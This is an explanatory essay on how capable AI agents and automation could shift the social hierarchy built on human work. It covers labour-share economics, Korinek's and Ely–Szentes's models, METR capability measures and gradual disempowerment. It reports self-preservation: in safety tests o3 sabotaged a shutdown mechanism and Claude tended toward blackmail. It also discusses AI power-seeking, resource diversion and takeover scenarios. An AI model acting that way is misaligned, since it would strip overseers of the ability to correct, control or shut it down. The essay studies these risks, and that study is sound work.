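# Automation of Labour and Whether Capable AI Agents Could Challenge the Social Hierarchy Built on Human Work

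## What the argument says and where it comes from

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. So far, machines have taken over particular tasks, such as weaving, connecting telephone calls or adding up accounts, and people have moved to the tasks that remained. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all or nearly all the economically valuable work that people do, would leave few tasks to move to. Economists, political theorists and AI safety researchers ask what AGI would do to the social hierarchy, meaning how people are ranked by whether they direct work, do it or receive its proceeds. Some expect AI systems themselves to challenge this hierarchy. Others think people could lose their place in it even if every machine follows its instructions. Still others think most people would keep their position or end up better off.

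### The five premises

The argument that capable AI could upset the hierarchy has five parts, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. AI systems that can solve problems in general can do most paid work.
2. People's standing, at work and in politics, rests partly on the fact that others need their work.
3. These AI systems pursue goals over long periods.
4. An agent has reason to contest its place if resources would serve its goals and a shutdown would defeat them.
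5. Incentives such as pay, legal rights or penalties may restrain such an agent, or may fail to.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for people to lose influence. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with software that does exactly what the directors ask. The staff lose their wages and the power to slow the company down by striking or quitting, which was their main leverage over the directors. If most employers, tax offices and armies do the same, a large part of the population has less bargaining power, even if the software has no aims of its own.

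This conclusion is weaker than it may look. The word "partly" in premise 2 matters because people also have votes, property and legal rights, which they keep if they lose their jobs. Premise 1 concerns what AI systems can do, but employers also care what they cost. Economists' models also differ on whether wages would fall even under full automation.

For AI agents to be the challengers, premises 3 and 4 must also hold. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow an example from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not mention power, but more money and computing would help the agent reach the target, and it will miss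 the target if someone switches it off in the second week. Premise 4 requires no more than this, so the agent does not need resentment or a wish to rule. Researchers call the resulting behaviour power-seeking, which means acting to keep options open and gain resources because these help with almost any goal. Theorists have proved results about when to expect it.

An agent's reason to act can be outweighed by other reasons, such as a goal of stopping when told to. Premise 4 is therefore most worrying when a system is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Hadfield and Koh compare AI training with employment to explain why developers cannot simply rule this out. Just as no contract lists everything an employer wants from a worker, no training target lists everything a developer wants from AI systems, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Hadfield and Koh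 also cite safety tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it understood to be trying to shut it down.

Those tests show that the behaviour premise 4 describes can occur, but they do not settle whether current systems have the lasting goals premise 3 requires. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose roughly as a textbook economic agent would, with consistent preferences over risk and time. They also cite later work in which researchers dispute whether those preferences are stable. Hadfield and Koh think economists have too little evidence to treat AI agents as if they were people.

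Premise 1 also matters to the machine challenge because it describes how agents could gain the means to mount one, while premises 3 and 4 concern their motive. If a company or a government can no longer run without its AI agents, the bargaining power its workers lost goes to whoever owns or commands those agents, provided the agents are obedient. If the agents pursue aims of their own, they gain some of that power themselves, and premise 5 becomes the practical question of what anyone could offer or threaten to make cooperation the better choice for them.

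### Income, compute and two kinds of delayed reward

The economic terms "labour share" and "compute" recur throughout the debate. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. If a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60%, and the other 40 goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Compute means the computing resources that AI systems use, chiefly chips and the energy to run them. A company that replaces staff with AI agents spends on compute what it used to spend on wages, so much of the argument about who would gain concerns who would own the compute.

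Reinforcement learning is the training method that matters most for premises 3 and 4. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training adjusts the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers usually apply it to a model already trained to predict text.

Rewards can come late in two senses that are easy to confuse. Deferred pay is pay that an employer holds back so that a worker who cheats or leaves loses it. A shop assistant who will get a bonus in December if she still works there has a reason to stay through November. In AI training, a delayed reward is one that arrives only after a long series of actions, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Someone learning to bake bread has the same difficulty, because the loaf comes out of the oven hours after the kneading and a bad loaf alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

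A shop assistant who is offered a bonus already wants money, knows about the bonus and plans around it. Reward in training can change what an AI system tends to do on later attempts, and perhaps what it aims at, even if the system has no notion that a reward exists. Evidence about how people respond to bonuses and pensions therefore does not apply to trained agents without further argument.

### Slaves, machines and robots

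The idea that hierarchy depends on the need for labour is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle described the servant as a living tool that uses lifeless ones. He wrote that if the shuttle could weave and the plectrum play the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". This is close to the first two premises, but Aristotle considered only the master's side and did not discuss what would happen to the slaves.

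Aristotle's imaginary tools work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others", so they pose no threat to the master. He also had a second defence of the hierarchy, which would still apply if shuttles moved by themselves. He held that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature the master, and whoever can only carry out the plan with the body is by nature the slave. Few people would defend slavery that way now, but anyone who ranked masters and servants by foresight would have trouble justifying an owner's authority over a machine that plans better than the owner does.

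Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, argued that people would keep improving machines until machines ranked above people as people rank above dogs and horses. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays for plants and animals. The letter is half joking (in a footnote, Butler identifies a vestigial organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe), and it ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. But the mechanism it describes deserves a serious reading. The machines gain supremacy without ambition or rebellion, because more and more people spend their lives tending them and because, by the time anyone objects, nobody can do without them.

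Butler saw one safeguard, which was that machines could not yet reproduce. They would need people to build and repair them, so they would have reason to treat people kindly. AGI would weaken that safeguard because building and repairing machines is paid work that it could also do. Hadfield and Koh describe a modern economic model, by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. As in Butler's letter, this can happen without any machine planning it.

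Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) added the revolt. It also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of a serf. A factory sells artificial workers, and its manager promises an age in which nobody has to work. People with nothing left to do stop having children. Then one of the factory's scientists makes some of the robots more like human beings, and the robots rise and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the play, people become superfluous before any robot rebels, and the rebellion needs a further cause, a change in what the robots want. Later retellings often merge these two developments.

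Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the automatic machine is the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. The comparison holds whether or not the machine has feelings, because the machine undercuts free workers on price. Wiener also warned that machines able to learn might escape human control if people stopped supervising them.

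The comparison with slavery supports premises 1 and 2 better than it supports premise 4. Enslaved people resisted because they had human wants that no master had given them. An AI agent's goals come from its training, and the history of slavery offers little evidence about whether training produces anything that would lead to resistance.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of progress towards premise 1 is the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers give an agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measure or estimate how long each would take a human expert. They then fit a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is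 50%.

That number has risen fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 at about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a middle forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 because the set had so few long tasks. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates. Some doublings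 are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although Faisal notes that the best recent model came closer than any had a year before. This is partly because of how agents are trained. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can score each attempt, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is one example, and managing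 people and running a business seem to be others.

Results from real workplaces are more modest again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities and judging the results. In November the company put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finish without help at 46%, as reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including two of the strongest available, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

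The investor and author Ramez Naam thinks the headline charts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used internal data from OpenAI and Google to work out the length of real task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart, at the same 80% level, were 33 and 41 times longer. Some gap is expected, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. But the gap is strikingly large, which counts against reading "a working week" as a week of anybody's actual job.

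On this evidence, premise 1 already holds for a good deal of well-specified software work, but not yet for most occupations. The time horizon is a poorer guide to premise 3 than its name suggests, because it measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. METR cautions against reading it as the time an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

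## The view that AI agents will compete with people for resources and authority

AI agents that did most paid work would use a great deal of electricity, land and hardware, and people need many of the same things. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek models what could follow. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people buy as investments. Korinek instead describes both as entities that consume resources, such as food or electricity, and supply work. This description doesn't require a server to be conscious or to want anything.

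### Two populations and one scarce resource

Korinek's model has four parts.

1. People and machines both supply work, and both absorb resources. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity, repairs and new chips.
2. A population grows if its members absorb more than they need to maintain and replace themselves, and shrinks if they absorb less.
3. Output comes from the two kinds of work, which can stand in for each other, and from a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy.
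4. People and machines between them absorb everything the economy produces.

Some combinations of people and machines can last indefinitely under these rules. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, calls the full set of them the absorption frontier. In the simplest version of the model, output Y is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed factor, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the fixed factor.

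Suppose an island has 100 units of land and α is one half, so output is √(land × work). Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. The island therefore supports exactly 100 people, who produce √(100 × 100) = 100 units. In a competitive market, each person earns 0.5 in wages and, if they own the land equally, 0.5 in rent.

Suppose machines arrive that also do one unit of work and need one unit of upkeep. The island still supports 100 workers of any kind, so each machine takes the place of a person. But if each machine does four units of work for the same upkeep, the frontier bends outward before it falls:

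| Machines | People the island can support | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 133 | 200 |
| 300 | 54 | 354 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 |

Up to about 67 machines, each added machine produces more than its upkeep, so the island can support more people. Beyond that, the land is so crowded that another machine adds less than its upkeep, and people make up the difference. In Korinek's general result, machines can benefit people only if their work per unit of upkeep exceeds people's by a factor of more than 1/(1−α), which is 2 on this island. A slight advantage over people isn't enough, because each added machine also crowds the land.

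Even at the best point for people, wages fall. With 67 machines on the island, the wage drops from 0.5 to 0.25, while the rent per person rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The islanders come out ahead as a group because they own the land, but an islander without land loses half of her income. Korinek says this point could describe either an economy in which people own everything, including the machines, or one in which the machines "are emancipated but broke", free to work but earning only their upkeep. At the other end of the frontier, machines own all the land, and the economy still functions while producing only for machines. Korinek rejects the idea that businesses will always need people as customers.

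### How machines could price people out

Machines could gain control of the fixed factor through the market or outside it. In the market, they might start with some wealth, earn more because they are more productive, or save more because they are more patient. Outside it, Korinek suggests, they might use superior intelligence to extract payments, or use force. Computer viruses are a small existing example of machines taking resources without buying them.

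AI agents could deprive people of resources by outbidding them. Suppose a town and a fleet of AI agents bid for 100 units of electricity a day and each spends $500. The price settles at $10 and each side gets 50 units. The agents earn more than they cost, and the surplus pays for more agents. When the fleet's daily spending reaches $2,000, the price is $25 and the town's $500 buys 20 units. When it reaches $4,500, the price is $50 and the town gets 10. If the townspeople need 20 units to stay warm, they can no longer afford enough, even though their income hasn't fallen and nobody has stolen from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same mechanism for whole economies, where total output can rise while land, energy and raw materials become so expensive that people struggle to afford necessities.

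The result reverses if the town owns the power station. It can keep its 50 units and sell the rest to the fleet at a price that makes everyone in town rich. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, cites the economist Wassily Leontief's suggestion that human labour might be replaced as horses were after tractors arrived. The comparison is a good one for wages, but many people own land, houses or shares, while horses owned nothing. People without such assets are closer to the horse's position.

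### Machines that copy themselves too often

Korinek's model describes where the economy can end up, but it does not explain why machines would take more than their makers intend. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) offers one mechanism, the unplanned spread of "mutant" machines. Each firm in its model runs one machine and buys electricity from a fixed supply. The machine first makes a set number of new machines with the same software, then makes goods for people. Well-designed software makes exactly one replacement for its own machine, but a copying error can produce software that makes slightly more than one.

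If buyers can read the software exactly, the price of the faulty machines can drop to zero. Their owners then have little reason to buy electricity for them, and the fault dies out. If buyers can't read it at all, faulty machines get as much electricity as the others and multiply.

Ely and Szentes consider the intermediate case the most realistic, where buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 of a machine, with small errors likelier than large ones, and buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine whose reading is too high for a normal one. Software that makes 1.05 copies is caught about one time in eight and dies out, because 1.05 × 0.875 is less than 1. Software that makes 1.01 copies is caught only about one time in 200, and 1.01 × 0.995 is more than 1, so its line doubles roughly every 140 generations. A more precise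 measure reduces the size of fault that can spread, but Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the measure is, some fault is small enough to spread, so the economy still ends up making only machines.

This startling conclusion follows from mild assumptions, but it depends on their details. The proof requires the probability of a measurement error to fall smoothly to zero as the error gets larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 line one time in 20 and it would die out. People in the model also keep control of the electricity, yet in the final state they supply it free to machines that make nothing for them, and the model has no government or power company that could refuse. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests two other changes to the model, making copying more expensive as machines spread and allowing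 people to write richer contracts with the machines.

A more basic objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. *The Selfish Machine* replies that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, where people can select for docility and obedience, but it agrees that AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Ely and Szentes's result weakens this reply somewhat, because buyers in their model also prefer well-behaved machines, but their selection fails because of a fault too small to notice.

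Agents could also divert resources while doing useful work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this as a leak, in which resources used for unintended ends reduce the surplus left for human consumption and reinvestment. Because nobody checks what is diverted, the losses build up unnoticed, and the paper predicts that a sudden crash is more likely than a slow decline. As in Korinek's island example, people could also benefit from the same machines, and the paper describes a stable regime in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and greatly raise human consumption.

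### Why an agent with a harmless goal might compete

The models so far include little about goals, which are the starting point of an older, verbal argument for competition. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess, which would behave, in Omohundro's words, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Like the agent told to make $1 million, the robot has reason to stop anyone switching it off and to gather computing power and energy.

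*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the argument its standard form in two theses. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be wise or kind. The general claim that AI agents will seek power rests on the second, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue survival, better technology and more resources, whatever their final goals. Even a modest goal may not limit this. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as this had no drawback for it and it had nothing better to do.

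Bostrom qualifies the thesis, which is strongest for a single superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources easily. An agent that can't gather them easily may find expansion not worth the effort, and one that faces rivals of similar strength has strategic reasons for restraint that Bostrom says nobody fully understands. Software that can copy itself may also have little reason to protect any particular copy. The agents that companies are now deploying have rivals, running costs and owners who can switch them off, so the argument applies to them much less directly.

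Philosophers have also questioned the scope of the thesis. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, grants that an AI's desires might be a random draw from all possible desires, and examines whether any version of the thesis is both true and strong enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. The formal results about power-seeking also depend on how the goals are sampled.

Bostrom points out that an agent that stands to gain from competing with people might still cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal, and stop when its situation changed. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have modelled this choice as a game. Growiec and Prettner (2025) say in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a clash of objectives, for example over energy or computing power, is enough to cause conflict, even without hostility.

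### From resources to authority

Growiec and Prettner give an economic reason why authority could pass to AI agents before any such clash. A firm that waits for people to approve each decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Managers who would prefer to keep control may have to give it up to stay in business. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, divides this shift into four stages. AI is first a calculator, then an adviser whose recommendations people approve, then a delegate that decides within goals people set, and finally an actor that interprets or sets the goals itself. Korinek thinks the economy is moving quickly from the second stage to the third, and gives algorithmic trading and ad pricing as examples.

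Delegation gives an agent authority that its owner can, at least formally, take back. It challenges the social hierarchy only if the owner would lose too much by taking that authority back or if the agent can prevent it. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI takeover would be irreversible because machine abilities would grow much faster than human ones. They also expect power to concentrate in one system because software can be copied perfectly and run on all available hardware. Both forecasts concern AI far more capable than today's, and neither follows from the fact that firms delegate.

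### Machines as property

One objection is that the fleet of agents bidding for electricity has no money of its own. Machines are legally property, so their earnings and spending are their owners'. On this view, the town that can't afford electricity is competing with a rich company, and the remedy is taxes or regulation, whether the company's wealth comes from software or oil.

Korinek replies that ownership gives less control than it seems to, citing corporations, which absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves and accumulate wealth, while their shareholders have very limited control over what they do. Korinek regards high-tech corporations as the forerunners of artificially intelligent agents, and has written that governments, corporations and markets all developed "interests of their own". Machines already absorb a large amount of resources. Korinek's 2019 slides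 classify American consumption, which was 68% of GDP in 2018, as human absorption, and investment, which was 18%, as machine absorption. They count government spending, another 17%, as shared between people and machines. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms that year.

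Korinek's comparison with corporations only partly supports the argument. People still benefit from investment, because most of it goes into producing things they will consume later. An oven contains steel, for example, but it does not compete with people for steel, because bakers use it to make their bread. Shareholders may have little say in how a company is run, but they still collect dividends and can sell their shares, and the executives who ignore them are people too. However, the legal owners of a corporation can gradually lose control of it while keeping their title. An AI agent that its owner could not understand or supervise would widen this gap between ownership and control, even though the law would still treat the owner as being in charge.

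### The conditions for losing the competition

Korinek's own theorem says what would save people. If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- machines have no property rights, and people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep
- machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into goods for people
- machines need something that only human labour can provide

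The third is a modern version of Butler's safeguard, and AGI would remove it by definition. The second looks doubtful, since data centres and households draw on the same electricity, but it is a matter of degree. If fusion or cheap solar power made energy plentiful, people and AI agents would have much less reason to bid against each other for it. When Growiec and Prettner model growth, they assume that energy will not limit it, which is hard to reconcile with a fight over energy.

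The argument therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and the models assume an answer to it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a "jungle economy", where the strong take what they like from the weak, and shows that an AI would take everything if it were insatiable and stronger than every human. An AI that needed only part of the world's resources would leave the rest. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assumes instead that government still works. It treats an economy dominated by autonomous AGI as a stock to harvest, like a fishery, and analyses how much people should take each year and how much they should leave to grow. In its simple case, the best annual tax on AGI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or around 4%. Neither paper gives evidence about whether superhuman machines would be more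 likely to obey tax law or to take what they like.

The first condition could also fail gradually through voluntary sales. If the law ever let agents own property, patient agents could buy land and energy from people who preferred money now. To address this, Korinek proposes a human "reservation", under which people would hold resources with restricted property rights.

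## The view that people lose power without any machine revolt

Korinek's reservation would protect people from machines that own property and outbid them. Other writers expect people to lose power even if machines own nothing and always follow instructions. Their argument relies only on premises 1 and 2, that AI systems do most paid work and that people lose the leverage that came from being needed.

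These writers disagree about where that leverage goes. In the concentration version, it goes to the people who own or command the AI systems. In the drift version, nobody keeps it for long, because companies, governments and cultures gradually stop responding to people, eventually including the people who are supposed to run them.

### Money that can buy talent

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) begins its account of how power becomes concentrated with a large office-based company. In its example, an AI system costs $10,000 a year and works faster and better than a junior analyst. The company first hires fewer analysts, which requires no layoffs. In the next recession it dismisses its existing analysts, and then their managers as the systems improve. Eventually only the top executives remain, and in the most speculative stage the board replaces them with AI too.

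Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". At each stage, the people who decide on the cuts rank above the people who lose their jobs, so those with the most power to stop the process have the least reason to. If a company's executives refuse to make the cuts, it risks losing business to a cheaper rival. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and the value of personal relationships to slow the process in some industries.

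Replacing workers would also change what money can do. In a chapter that grew out of an earlier essay by Laine, Drago and Laine argue that money will matter more after AGI, contrary to the common claim that it won't matter, because money is bad at buying talent today. Suppose an investor with $1 billion wants a new cancer drug. An investor who knows little biology can't tell a brilliant researcher from a merely confident one. Brilliant researchers are also rare, and many would rather pursue their own ideas. If the best researcher is software, these problems disappear. The investor can run thousands of copies of a system with a proven record, and every copy will work on the drug.

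AI that can replace human talent would close the usual route to power for people without money. Founders, scientists and writers have often started with little and risen because money alone couldn't match their talent. A venture capital fund that can run hundreds of AI start-ups does not need human founders. Drago and Laine think politics might change least, since voters probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules. In their best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but almost nobody can change their position, and status depends on things like having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

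The argument is more convincing about workers than about money in general. If every investor can hire the same excellent researcher, hiring one gives no investor an edge. The advantage would then go to whoever owns what remains scarce, such as chips, energy or land, as it does in Korinek's island example. Only some of today's rich own those things, so the ranking among owners might change more than Drago and Laine expect.

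### Governments that no longer need their people

Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

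Schools show how this could work. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by asking who would fund the schools. If a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $400,000 in tax on her wages, the school has paid for itself. If she never earns a wage, the school only costs the government money, and the government will keep it open only if voters insist or its leaders care. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. A large rise in the share from corporate taxes would be a warning sign. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

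A majority without wages would have good reason to demand a basic income, but governments also compete with each other, and a country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states can keep only the social structures that survive such competition. In the industrial era, free, educated and prosperous citizens made a state more competitive, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle the outcome, because institutions and cultures are slow to change. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it shared the proceeds widely.

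How much pressure competition would put on people depends on the cost of supporting them. If AI made a country ten times richer, paying everyone the equivalent of today's average income would take about a tenth of national income, a smaller share than rich countries typically spend on social programmes now. The share would be larger if land and energy became very expensive. Drago and Laine respond to hopes of abundance by arguing that greed and rivalry have no natural limit. That is true, but it doesn't show that spending a tenth of national income on support would decide a contest between states.

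### How the losses could feed on themselves

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He describes three "amplifiers" that could make AI far more disruptive than earlier automation: economic concentration, the breakdown of democratic institutions and a collapse in human productivity.

Power starts to concentrate when governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and privacy, and protect them from competition. These companies use cheap capital to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. They can also raise prices once customers depend on them. Suppose an accounting firm dismisses staff who cost $8 million a year and rents AI for $1 million. The next year, the AI company asks for $7 million. The firm pays because it has lost its staff and rebuilt its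 systems around the AI. An AI company that supplies a whole country could threaten to withdraw its systems, which would have the same effect as a national strike.

This requires a few companies to stay well ahead of the rest. Carvalho thought that became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model that anyone could download. Democratic institutions could still break down and human productivity could collapse even if the AI industry remained competitive.

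Carvalho argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots threatened industry. If robots run the factories, unrest does the owners less harm. Owners could also withdraw from the economy that governments tax. A family with a car factory now pays tax on its profits and payroll, and again when it spends the money. If it converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages to tax. By contrast, even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and had obligations to them. A government could still tax the family's land or robots, but somebody would have to make it do so.

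In the productivity argument, Carvalho suggests that the human standard used to define AGI, usually treated as fixed, could fall. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of entrants in coding competitions, while its predecessor had been about average. A student who reads this may decide not to learn to code. If many students do the same, the next group of programmers is weaker, and the same program might beat 95% of them. Firms then automate more, and even fewer students learn to code. People also learn skills and work habits from those around them, so the decline could spread to people who never considered coding.

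The 95% figure is a thought experiment, and Carvalho cites evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and software. Carvalho's closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. But colonisers seized land and took children from their families, so this history shows that a society can lose its skills, but not that competition from a better tool would be enough to cause the loss.

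### Influence that nobody takes

In the drift version of this view, people can lose power even if owners aren't selfish. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe this version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run them, which ties them to human needs even when nobody is steering. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

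A café, for example, has coffee without anyone voting for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and customers have wages to spend. If AI systems did all the work, the café might still have coffee, but only for people with money from a source other than wages.

Firms would replace people for ordinary commercial reasons. They can copy an AI system much faster than they can train a worker, and they owe it no minimum wage. People who expect a job to disappear also stop training for it, which gives firms another reason to automate. This could feel like progress for a long time, because people may grow richer even as their share of economic decisions shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment and distinguishes it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

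Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A harmful idea can spread widely, but a sect that forbids its members to farm or have children will run out of members. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, an idea could thrive without benefiting its human followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and they became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

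Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and an army of obedient machines would remove that worry. AI systems could also draft laws so complex that citizens would need other AI systems to understand them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

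Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that could let these systems correct each other can also carry harmful influence. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have reason to do the same.

A remedy for one loss of power can also cause another. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and pays $8,000 of it in tax, so the government depends on her slightly. If she loses her job and receives $40,000 in basic income, she depends on the government. She is no poorer, but some influence has shifted from her to the government. If the government instead protects people from manipulative AI by regulating what they read and watch, it gains power over what they think. Giving voters more control over the government has a different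 drawback, because AI-made culture may have shaped what they want.

*Position* (2026) supports taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It argues that governments will lose their reason to look after citizens once most of their revenue comes from AI, so they should pass the tax before then. The tax could pay for a great deal of support, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI revenue. A later government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and cut the support.

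### Where the drift might begin

Writers who accept this mechanism disagree about where it starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. As evidence that this has begun, it says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but the work it cites dates from 2014, which is too early to settle a dispute about the following decade.

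*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) focuses on which problems governments notice. Officials rush to provide emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses. A gradual decline in people's economic role prompts no such response, so it continues while officials deal with the latest crisis. A government could therefore fail to act without anyone having decided that people no longer matter.

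*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, suggests that people could start losing power in ordinary offices. They will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Suppose a columnist lets an assistant choose her arguments and publishes three times as often as her colleagues. If editors reward output, her colleagues will have to do the same or leave. A person would still sign every column, but the columns may then express the assistant's values more than any columnist's.

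### Whether leaders would lose power too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. As long as machines are property, the income they earn goes to people, though perhaps to very few. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money will choose which to watch and read. If AI systems are truthful and obedient, the few dozen people who lead the dominant governments and AI companies would learn if they were about to lose power, and would have strong reason to prevent it.

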